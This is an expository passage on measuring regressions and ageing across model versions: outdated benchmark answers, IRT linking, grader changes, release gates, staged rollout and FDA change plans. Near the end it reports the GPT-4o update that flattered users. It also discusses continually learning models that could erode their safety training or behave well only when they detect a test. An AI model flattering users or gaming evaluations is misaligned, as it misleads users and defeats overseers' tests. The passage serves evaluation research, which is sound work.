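The nine points that version 3 lost on period 1 could come from forgetting or from outdated answers in the test set, and someone has to check those answers to find out. Suppose re-labelling shows that the correct answer has changed in only 40 cases, and that version 1 gave the old answer to all 40 while version 3 gives the current one. Those cases account for four of the nine points.

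| How the team scores period 1 | Version 1 | Version 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, all 1,000 cases | 95.0 | 86.0 | −9.0 |
| Corrected answers, all 1,000 cases | 91.0 | 90.0 | −1.0 |
| Only the 960 cases with unchanged answers | 94.8 | 89.6 | −5.2 |

Correcting the answers shrinks the gap to one point instead of five, because version 1 loses credit for the same 40 cases on which version 3 gains it. The one-point gap is the right figure for deciding which version now answers these requests better, but it hides the forgetting, which appears only on the cases whose answers haven't changed. On those cases, version 3 has a net loss of 50 correct answers.

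The person who re-labels should check passes as well as failures, without seeing either version's answers. A fluent answer from the new version may otherwise persuade them that the old answer is out of date.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five popular tests of factual knowledge, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and used an automated search to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One test, for instance, still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

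Outdated answer keys lower some models' scores more than others'. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. Llama 2, an older and weaker model, was marked wrong for this reason on 9% to 15%. A team that replaced Llama 2 with GPT-4o mini could therefore mistake the newer model's more current answers for forgetting.

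The results also show that a benchmark's age is a poor guide to how many of its answers are out of date, and the kind of question seems to matter more. BoolQ and Natural Questions came out two months apart in 2019, but 64% of the time-sensitive answers in BoolQ were out of date, compared with 24% in Natural Questions.

Automated re-labelling also makes mistakes. Reviewers judged that 89.5% of the retrieved answers reflected the evidence the search had found. If the other 10.5% were wrong and differed from the recorded answers, the true share of outdated answers in Natural Questions could be as low as 15%. The problem is worse when few answers have changed. If 4% of answers are out of date and the search is wrong 10% of the time, about 14% would look outdated, and most of those would be false alarms. A person should therefore check each proposed correction.

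Some test cases also contain documents, which can go out of date along with the answers. BoolQ, for example, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, one Qwen model's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the old answer key. With the passage, they matched the old key more often than current facts, by 12 percentage points. If the shop corrects its test answer about the return period, it must also replace the old policy page in the test. Otherwise, the model can pass only by contradicting the page it was given.

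A large team may have too many cases to check by hand. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends a statistic that can help it choose which ones to check: the correlation, across models, between the score on one case and the total score on all the others. A correlation near or below zero suggests a faulty case. An outdated reference answer can cause this, because better models are more likely to give the current answer and be marked wrong. The calculation requires every model's result on every case, so a team that saves only overall scores can't do it.

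### Sixty tables across different kinds of model

In *Drift Happens* (July 2026), Holzinger and Colletti made 60 tables of this kind to compare how different model designs age. The tables covered three tasks: telling male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and sorting scientific papers by subject. For each period, they trained a new version on all the data so far, then tested it on every period, earlier and later. They set aside 30% of each period's data for testing, so no version was tested on cases it had seen in training.

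They summarised each table with two averages. The first covers the diagonal, where each version is tested on new cases from the last period it trained on. The second covers all later periods, and the decay is the first average minus the second. In the shop's table, the diagonal averages 94 and the later periods average 84.3, so the decay is 9.7 points.

| Task and model | Diagonal | Later periods |
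|---|---|---|
| Portraits: large convolutional network, accuracy | 93% | 79% |
| Portraits: small network with no built-in sense of space, accuracy | 69% | 62% |
| Portraits: DINOv3, pretrained and frozen, accuracy | 66% | 58% |
| Reviews: small recurrent network, error | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Reviews: small network that ignores word order, error | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Reviews: DeBERTa-v3, pretrained and frozen, error | 0.81 | 0.85 |

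The models that fitted their own period best declined the most. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, lost up to 13.9 points on the portraits, compared with 7.1 for the steadiest model. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the details that best separate the classes in one period, such as hairstyles, are the first to change. When sorting scientific papers, all the models trained on the task did about equally well at first and then lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. They all used the same pretrained word representations, which already captured most of what a paper was about.

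A model whose performance declines slowly can still be the worse choice. The large convolutional network was still the most accurate on later portraits, 17 points ahead of the steadiest model. On the reviews, the recurrent network also kept a lower average error than the network that ignored word order. The ranking can change at very long gaps, where all the portrait models approached the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

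The portrait results also show that a row measures more than drift. The large convolutional network trained on data up to 1944 was 97% accurate on that year's portraits and 80% accurate on later ones. With training data up to 1978, its accuracy rose from 86% on that year's portraits to 91% on later ones. Ageing is unlikely to have improved the model, so the 1978 portraits were probably harder to classify than most later ones.

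The study provides less evidence about forgetting. Holzinger and Colletti's "forgetting curves" show accuracy on periods after training, so they measure ageing as the term is used here. They also trained every version on the full history, whereas a team that trains mainly on recent failures may lose more accuracy on old cases. The networks they trained themselves were small, with at most 2.2 million trainable weights.

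### Linking an old test to a new one

The table works only if the cases in each column stay the same. When a team replaces its test set, a score of 92 on the old test and 88 on the new one may reflect the same ability. To relate the two sets of scores, the team can run the same systems on both tests and fit a line through the results, or it can keep an anchor set, a group of cases that appear unchanged in both.

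METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks to its test and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks and moved to new testing software (METR, 2026).

The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Among models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. The two doubling-time estimates used slightly different sets of models, but the models themselves had not changed. METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the change.

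Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to seven systems with scores on both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 · log₂(old horizon).

The slope is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If it were exactly one, the revision would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and a single correction would convert old scores into new ones. Because the slope is higher, a twofold lead in horizon on the old test becomes a 2.3-fold lead on the new one, and a 16-fold lead becomes a 28-fold lead. Progress therefore also looks faster on the new test. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found.

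Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. The fit also treats the old scores as exact, and errors in them tend to flatten a fitted line, so the true slope may be steeper. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would reliably detect only slopes that differ from one by about 25% or more. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 systems, although fewer might be enough if the team chose systems spread across the range of scores.

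The choice of scale also affects whether a new test appears to shift scores or stretch them. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the slope was 0.976, which suggests a shift. With plain percentages, it was 1.312, which suggests a stretch.

Similar rankings on an old and a new test do not show that the tests are interchangeable. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a refreshed version of a test for models that read images and ran six models on both versions. The models' average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.52 for scores on individual tasks. Even a high correlation does not mean that a team can keep its old pass mark, because the correlation would be the same if every model scored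 ten points lower on the new test.

Changing the statistical analysis can also change a score. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Recomputing every version's score from saved results keeps such a correction from looking like a change in the models.

### The Rasch model

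Linking gets harder when the tests have few systems or cases in common. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, handles this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a similar idea to put models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale.

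The simplest version is the Rasch model. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal θ − β. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is two units higher. The difference in log-odds between two models is the same on every question, so in principle a team can compare them using easy questions or hard ones.

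Suppose the shop has anchor questions that all have difficulty 0, and version 4 passes 88% of them. Its ability is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. It also passes 73% of a new set of questions, which gives log-odds of about 1, so the new questions have difficulty of about 1. Version 5 takes only the new test and passes 82%. Its ability is therefore about 2.5, and it should pass about 93% of the old anchors. Version 5 is better than version 4, even though it scored 82% on the new test and version 4 scored 88% on the anchors.

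Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, maintain a growing test in this way. They set the difficulty of each anchor question by having nine reference models answer it 40 times each. Before new questions are added, the same nine models answer them, which places the questions on the existing scale. This kind of linking is easier with AI models than with people because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with human test-takers.

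The Rasch model assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. A version that gets better at customs questions but worse at returns questions violates this assumption, and its estimated ability may stay the same even as it forgets. Using a separate scale for each kind of request helps, but each scale then needs enough questions of its own.

More elaborate models of ability also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a position paper, notes that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong. A team should therefore decide before it sees the results whether its release gate depends on accuracy or on estimated ability.

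### Finding an anchor that has drifted

An anchor is useful only if its difficulty stays the same relative to the other anchors. The shop's question about the return period would not meet this condition after the rule changed. The table gives invented difficulty estimates for five anchors from two separate calibrations.

| Anchor question | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing a return label | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
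| Delivery time | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Changing an address | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Using a gift card | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Length of the return period | −0.5 | 1.3 | +1.8 |

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary in each calibration, so a common shift of about −0.3 means nothing by itself. The average change over all five anchors is +0.12, because the return-period question pulls it up. That question is 1.68 away from the average, and no other is more than 0.52 away. The team removes it and recalculates the average, a step psychometricians call *purification*. The new average is −0.3, and the remaining four questions are all within 0.1 of it.

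In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe how Duolingo does this on a large scale for its English test. They linked four quarters of results, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. Each quarter's scale has its own zero point and unit, so the link has the form A · θ + B. The procedure fits a provisional link, removes the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors and fits again, up to five times. The remaining anchors need to be stable only as a group, since small changes in opposite directions cancel out. The procedure removes the worst tenth even if no anchors have drifted, which matters little with thousands of anchors but could be wasteful with fifty.

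An anchor can also become too easy, for example if it leaks into a model's training data. The standard check looks for questions that are easier for one of two groups of test-takers with equal ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this by grouping models according to whether they came out before or after a benchmark. The check failed because newer models are also more capable. In one dataset of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no older model to compare with. With 69 models, the sign of the estimated effect on one benchmark depended on how the questions were weighted.

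They therefore compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases that test the same skill. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Because a paraphrase can be harder for every model, they subtracted the gap between the two scores for an uncontaminated model. The remaining gap averaged 19 percentage points among models deliberately trained on the test questions, and was almost zero among models trained only on legitimate data. Across 47 public models, switching to paraphrases hardly changed the ranking. A team can use the same method on the period 1 cases. If version 1 had seen some of them in training, part of its score of 95 came from remembering the wording, and the later decline overstates the loss of skill.

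None of these checks can tell an outdated answer from forgetting. If version 3 has forgotten how to handle return labels, the return-label anchor will look unusually hard for it, just as the return-period anchor does. A team that automatically drops every misfitting anchor may therefore delete its evidence of forgetting. It should re-label the flagged cases first and remove only those with faulty answers or wording. Unrelated models can help it decide where to look. If several of them agree on an answer that differs from the expected one, the expected answer is probably out of date. If only the team's own new version fails, forgetting is more likely.

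### When the grader changes

A new grader can change every score even when what it grades stays the same, as with the relevance graders that Yu and colleagues compared. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared eight language models as graders on four sets of answers and tested 18 upgrades from one model to the next in the same family. Only two upgrades gave a reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up, and no grader was best on all four sets. A team therefore can't assume that a newer grader is more accurate.

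The simplest protection is to keep the grader's model, prompt, settings and pass mark the same for every version. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, do this for Meta's tests of coding agents. On two related benchmarks, they found that a grader from another company ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher on a scale of 100, so a pass mark set with one grader would be wrong for the other.

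Suppose a team has to change graders, and version 1 of its model scored 95 with the old grader while version 3 scores 86 with the new one. The team can score the saved outputs of both versions with both graders.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1's saved outputs | 95 | 89 |
| Version 3's outputs | 92 | 86 |

Here the new grader lowers both scores by six points, and the other three points come from the model itself. If the new grader had lowered version 3 by six points and version 1 by only one, the difference would come from something particular to version 3's answers, such as their length. People would then have to grade a sample of the disputed answers to find out which grader is right.

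This works only if the team has kept the outputs. While building one benchmark, Shahidi and colleagues did not store the code their agents wrote, so they had to run the models again before they could test other graders. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with debates between graders. When their software couldn't read a grader's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. They had saved neither the original replies nor a record of these failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent improvement came from the debate.

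The rest of the setup can also affect scores. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a team can credit a score difference to the model only if the surrounding software, environment, grader and computing budget are the same or closely matched. An agent's instructions, its memory and even the program that runs the model can change what it does. If the shop changes the model and the surrounding software together, the table compares whole systems. That may be the comparison its customers care about, but a lower score does not show that the model has forgotten anything.

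### What the table cannot identify

Some old requests stop arriving. If the shop no longer sells gift cards, questions about using them may have no right answer today, and the team can't use re-labelling to tell forgetting from outdated answers. The team can still measure whether version 3 gives last year's answer less often than version 1 did. Whether that matters depends on whether gift cards will come back, which the team can't predict from any score. The team also can't draw more requests from a past period, so a column that began with 50 cases will remain imprecise.

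Old conditions can disappear as well. An agent that searches the web will find today's pages when it answers a question from period 1, so its result differs from the one it would have produced then. Saving a copy of the pages avoids this. Providers also withdraw old models, which leaves gaps in the table. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A team that depends on a provider's model should run it on the newest cases and save the outputs before the provider withdraws it.

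Outcomes that arrive late affect the newest column, which a team usually needs most. Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans, of which 100 will default within two years, 40 of them in the first six months. After six months, the lender knows only those 40 outcomes for certain, because any of the other loans may still default. If it scores a model only on loans with known outcomes, it tests the model on early defaults alone. It can make the columns comparable by scoring every period's loans on whether they defaulted within six months, but it will then have to wait another 18 months to learn whether the new version is any better at predicting the other 60 defaults.

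## Whether release checks catch a loss before users do

A table of versions and periods takes months to fill, but a team usually has to decide on an update within days. Much of what it sees in that time is noise. Suppose a system passes each task 90% of the time and its runs are independent. If the team runs it twice and treats the second run as a new version, 10% of the tasks that passed the first time will fail the second time, so the negative flip rate is 10% even though the system hasn't changed.

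A gate that requires every test to pass can block a system that hasn't changed. If 300 tests each independently pass 99% of the time, all 300 will pass in only about 5% of runs (0.99³⁰⁰). Developers would probably start rerunning the suite until it passed, even when a failure was real.

### Separating real losses from noise

One remedy is to run each test several times. If each test runs three times and counts as failed only when at least two runs fail, an unchanged system passes all 300 tests 91% of the time. But a test whose pass rate has dropped from 99% to 50% still passes half the time. With ten runs per test and up to two failures allowed, the unchanged system passes everything 97% of the time, and the gate catches the drop about 95% of the time. This requires 3,000 runs for every candidate version.

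A team can't use the overall pass rate to predict how many flips to expect, because some tasks are steadier than others. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the system passed 96%, but only 1.6% of those passes turned into failures on a rerun, compared with the 4% expected if every request were equally likely to fail. The simplest way to estimate the expected number of flips is to run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. If 1,000 tasks produce 35 negative flips between two runs of the old version and 40 between the old version and the new one, most of the 40 would probably have happened without the update.

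Suppose the new version also has 60 positive flips, tasks that the old version failed and the new one passed. Its score rises from 880 to 900. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 900 tasks on which the versions agree, because they carry no information about which is better. If the update made no difference overall, each of the 100 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

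z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0.

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence of a real gain. Sadeghian and colleagues used the same formula to decide whether to keep a retrained model. If the team had treated the two scores as results on separate sets of tasks, z would have been only 1.4, because differences in difficulty between the sets would have counted as another source of error.

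McNemar's test checks only the net change, so an update can pass even if it breaks 40 tasks people rely on. The team can rerun those tasks several times on both versions to find out which of the 40 losses are real.

### A margin for each slice

A test may find no significant loss because it had too few cases. If an update changes a tenth of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the net loss must be at least five percentage points for a 300-case suite to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A release check that blocks only statistically significant losses will therefore let many smaller ones through.

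A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The team decides in advance on the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and releases the update only if the data rule out anything worse. With n cases, the condition at the usual 5% error rate is

(positive − negative flips) / n − 1.645 · √(positive + negative flips) / n > −margin.

The left side is roughly the worst plausible change. The table applies a three-point margin to three invented slices of the online shop's test set.

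| Slice | Cases | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change, in points | Worst plausible change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 400 | 12 | 10 | −0.5 | −2.4 | Pass |
| Customs | 200 | 4 | 10 | +3.0 | −0.1 | Pass |
| Gift cards | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | −6.6 | Fail |

The returns slice passes despite a small loss. The gift card slice shows no loss but fails because it has too few cases to support a conclusion. At the same rate of flips, it would need about 240 cases to pass, even if gains and losses balanced exactly.

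Margins are also harder to meet all at once when there are many of them. Suppose a team has 20 independent slices, each large enough to give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing. An update that is harmless on every slice will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. It therefore makes sense to set strict margins for the few slices where a failure would do the most harm, and to collect enough cases for those.

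### A gate tested on an unchanged agent

Tests on live traffic can also mislead because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Ren and Ahn (2026) measured this effect in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, using 8,537 turns (requests with their responses) from 1,136 users of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that they operate. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times, each time comparing the halves as if one had received a new version. Everyone had used the same agent, so any alarm was false.

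A test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. The gate tracks seven measures, and seven independent tests at the same threshold would raise at least one in about 28%. Ren and Ahn attribute the excess to similarity among each user's turns, especially those of a few heavy users. The agent failed on 3.6% of turns, or about 300. If one person accounted for 40 of those failures, the half containing that person's turns would have a failure rate almost one percentage point higher, which is enough to trigger the per-turn test.

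The researchers switched to a test that treats each user, rather than each turn, as the independent unit. They used half of the random splits to set a separate threshold for each measure. On the other half, the seven measures together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time.

They then tested what the improved gate could catch by damaging the logs of one half of the users. They blanked out answers, repeated requests and inserted unwanted text, and ran the test 300 times for each kind of damage at each strength. The table gives the smallest change that the gate detected 80% of the time.

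| Measure | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|
| Failed responses | 3.2 points |
| Unprompted mentions of the operating company | 2.1 points |
| File-summary template used when there is no file | 1.5 points |
| Response time | 46% |
| Users repeating a request | 18.1 points |
| Users repeating a request after a failure | 35.5 points |

These are large losses. The failure rate would have to nearly double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, before the gate reliably detected the change. Users already repeated their request after 51.5% of failures, and that share would have to reach 87%. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting losses half as large would take about four times as many users.

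The experiment did not measure answer quality, which Ren and Ahn judge only on samples, so a version that answered promptly but wrongly could pass. Their own work shows that quality checks can easily go wrong. An automated judge found 90% of a set of long reports free of contradictions, but to save money they showed it only about 6% of the text. When they gave it 20 of these reports in full, only one passed. The gate had also not yet been used on a real release.

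### What a partial run can miss

Running every test several times is slow when each one involves a long task. Meta's analytics agent answers data questions for tens of thousands of users a month, and one run of its main 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied how well a partial run can stand in for a full one. It used 574 runs from 52 days of development, the first 287 to choose questions and fit the statistical models, and the last 287 for testing.

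They compared several ways of choosing questions. One was a fixed subset that covers the full range of difficulty. To build a subset of 200 questions, they ranked all 519 by difficulty, split the ranking into 200 groups and took the middle question from each. Another was adaptive testing, which uses the Rasch model described earlier to pick each question based on the answers so far. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

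| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed subset | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A more elaborate adaptive method, which allows for several kinds of ability, had a still lower error of 1.03 points on 200 questions. She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets, and let developers choose between 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. A fixed subset also asks every version the same questions, so developers can see which answers changed. A subset based on a single day's 14 runs was about as accurate as one based on four weeks of runs. Fixed subsets also beat random sampling on five other families of agents, without any new fitting.

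Reusing old results for questions that nearly always passed or failed was less accurate than random sampling. With about two thirds of the questions rerun, its error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample. It is also a poor way to look for regressions, because it records a pass, without checking, for questions that have always passed, and so misses any negative flips among them.

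She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how often a partial run misses a regression or leads to a different release decision. As indirect evidence, rankings from a fixed subset of 200 questions had a Kendall correlation of 0.859 with those from full runs, which means that the subset put about 7% of pairs of runs in the wrong order. The share would be higher for runs with similar scores, and an update usually scores close to the version it replaces. A fixed subset also leaves out the same 319 questions every time, so a fault confined to those questions would go unnoticed until someone ran the full benchmark. She and Lin recommend doing that periodically and choosing a new subset after any major change to the agent.

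### Losses hidden in an average

A small test suite can catch some large regressions if it includes the right kind of task. In one experiment in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, adding generic rules to the user's prompt reduced a small Qwen model's passes on questions about supplied documents from 26 out of 30 to 9. McNemar's test gives a z of at least 3.4 for that drop, whichever individual results changed. Prompts with stricter output rules improved the same model's data extraction, so a team that tested only extraction could have missed the danger of changing its prompt.

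Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, describe a test suite that separates such tasks and avoids most of the noise. Their agent takes food and drink orders, and much of it is ordinary code around a language model, such as code that recognises menu items, turns away irrelevant requests and checks prices. The tests run only this code, not the model, so an unchanged agent gives the same results every time. The team runs all 225 tests, which take 2.4 seconds, on every proposed change and blocks any change that lowers the pass rate of any slice.

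Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke seven layers of the agent, one at a time. For six of them, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the pass rate of the tests for the broken layer fell by 25 to 91 points. When they disabled the check for irrelevant requests, only four of the 238 tests in the baseline failed, but these were four of the 11 tests for that check. They concede that part of this is unsurprising, since they wrote each group of tests to detect faults in its own layer. The other groups' pass rates hardly changed, which is more informative because it helps developers locate the fault.

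The team had earlier missed a real regression. The agent had sometimes placed orders that customers had not confirmed, and a batch of fixes overcorrected. In about half of the conversation rounds in the affected period, a customer said "confirm" and the agent placed no order. The score from an automated judge of live conversations barely changed, and people found the problem only by reviewing the conversations exhaustively.

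The new suite would also have missed this failure, because four of its 23 slices contain no tests, including the one for the layer that failed. It reports those slices as uncovered instead of counting them as passes, so the team can at least see the gap. Zhang and colleagues also put two other old bugs back into the agent, and no test failed either time. So far the suite has caught faults that its designers planted, but they have not shown that it catches faults they did not foresee.

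### Releases that passed their checks

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users went through more checks than most companies run. Besides the offline tests and the live comparison, OpenAI had experts talk to the model and ran separate safety tests that could block a release. Some experts disliked the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable metrics more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update.

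A larger live comparison would not have helped, because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Ren and Ahn found a similar problem with return visits. Users were more likely to come back within a week after a session with a failure (79.1%) than after one without (60.4%), and many who came back after a failure were repeating the same request. A team that took return visits as a sign of satisfaction could therefore prefer the worse version.

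The GPT-4o update also combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, the company thought that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. It has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when live comparisons look good, and it has begun adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

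The instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter was one of three changes that harmed the product in the spring of 2026, and the other two were released for different reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program appear frozen. In its tests, answers had been slightly less capable and waits much shorter, so the release checks did detect the loss. The company judged the loss acceptable, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

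The third change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff all missed the bug. It affected only sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

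The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. Running its existing tests more times would have done little to catch the idle-session bug, because the tests did not reproduce the conditions that caused it. The case for more testing is stronger for the short-answer instruction, since broader evaluations did expose that fault.

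### Staged release and rollback

Because some faults will get past any test suite, many teams release an update in stages. They give the new version a small share of traffic, compare it with the old version, and expand the share if nothing goes wrong. The comparison is most useful when it also looks at each type of request separately. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 3.6% to 13.6% on one type that makes up 2% of traffic. The overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, and a team would need about 140,000 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting that. If the team looks at the affected type alone, it needs only about 6,000 requests per version, about 120 of them of that type. Both figures assume independent requests, so a real product would need more.

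Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. A trial that followed only new sessions for 30 minutes could not have exposed the idle-session bug. Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at one stage for a while. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

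Before OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new problems. A team can roll back only if it has kept the old version ready to run. Even a quick rollback does not undo the effects of bad advice that users have already followed or orders that an agent failed to place.

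### Advance approval for changes to medical AI

In medicine, a regulator can review the release checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to approve a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer sells the changed version. US law now allows an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

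In the 2024 edition of the guidance, which has the same three parts, FDA recommends that the manufacturer compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. Comparing with the original guards against bio-creep. If a version fails the criteria set in advance, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the planned change.

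One of the FDA's hypothetical examples uses a non-inferiority margin. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version must reduce false alarms significantly, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detects 90% and the margin is two points, the maker must show that every later version detects more than 88%.

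The 2024 text also addresses problems that arise in any update loop. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the results reflect current patients, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. A manufacturer that plans to reuse test data should explain how it will keep its developers from learning too much about the data. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. The plan no longer covers the change, so the company needs a new submission.

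The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan may be breaking the law. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found such plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the published descriptions, 83% included the methods for making and testing changes. The study did not examine whether updates made under a plan were safer. The rules may also have to change for generative AI. In an August discussion paper on devices that use it, FDA (2026) asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release.

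### When a test result expires

All these checks assume that the system stays the same between updates. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the devices can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change as people use them, so that the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests.

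The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with cyberattacks when evaluators test it. Some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the model learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, even if no attacker tries to weaken it. This learning could also overwrite its safety training, since the same weights store both. According to the post, leading models did not yet learn this way on a large scale as of January 2026.

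A release check's result could go out of date within weeks. If each day of learning breaks 0.1% of the answers that were still right, and none recover, losses would reach a 2% limit after about 20 days. The post proposes "drift bounds", which would require a new evaluation whenever the model moves too far from the tested version, and logs of what the model has learned. According to the post, nobody has fully developed these methods. Choosing a measure of distance would be difficult because even KL divergence is an imperfect guide to what a model has lost.

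The problem is milder for agents that store lessons in notes, because a team can find and delete a bad note. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights.

A learning system that is tested continuously may learn from the tests and behave well only when it detects one. A team could avoid this by copying the model every night, testing the copy with learning switched off and then deleting it. If the copy failed, the team could return to the last version that had passed. Users would still be using an untested version during the day, so the team would also need to limit how much the model can learn between tests.
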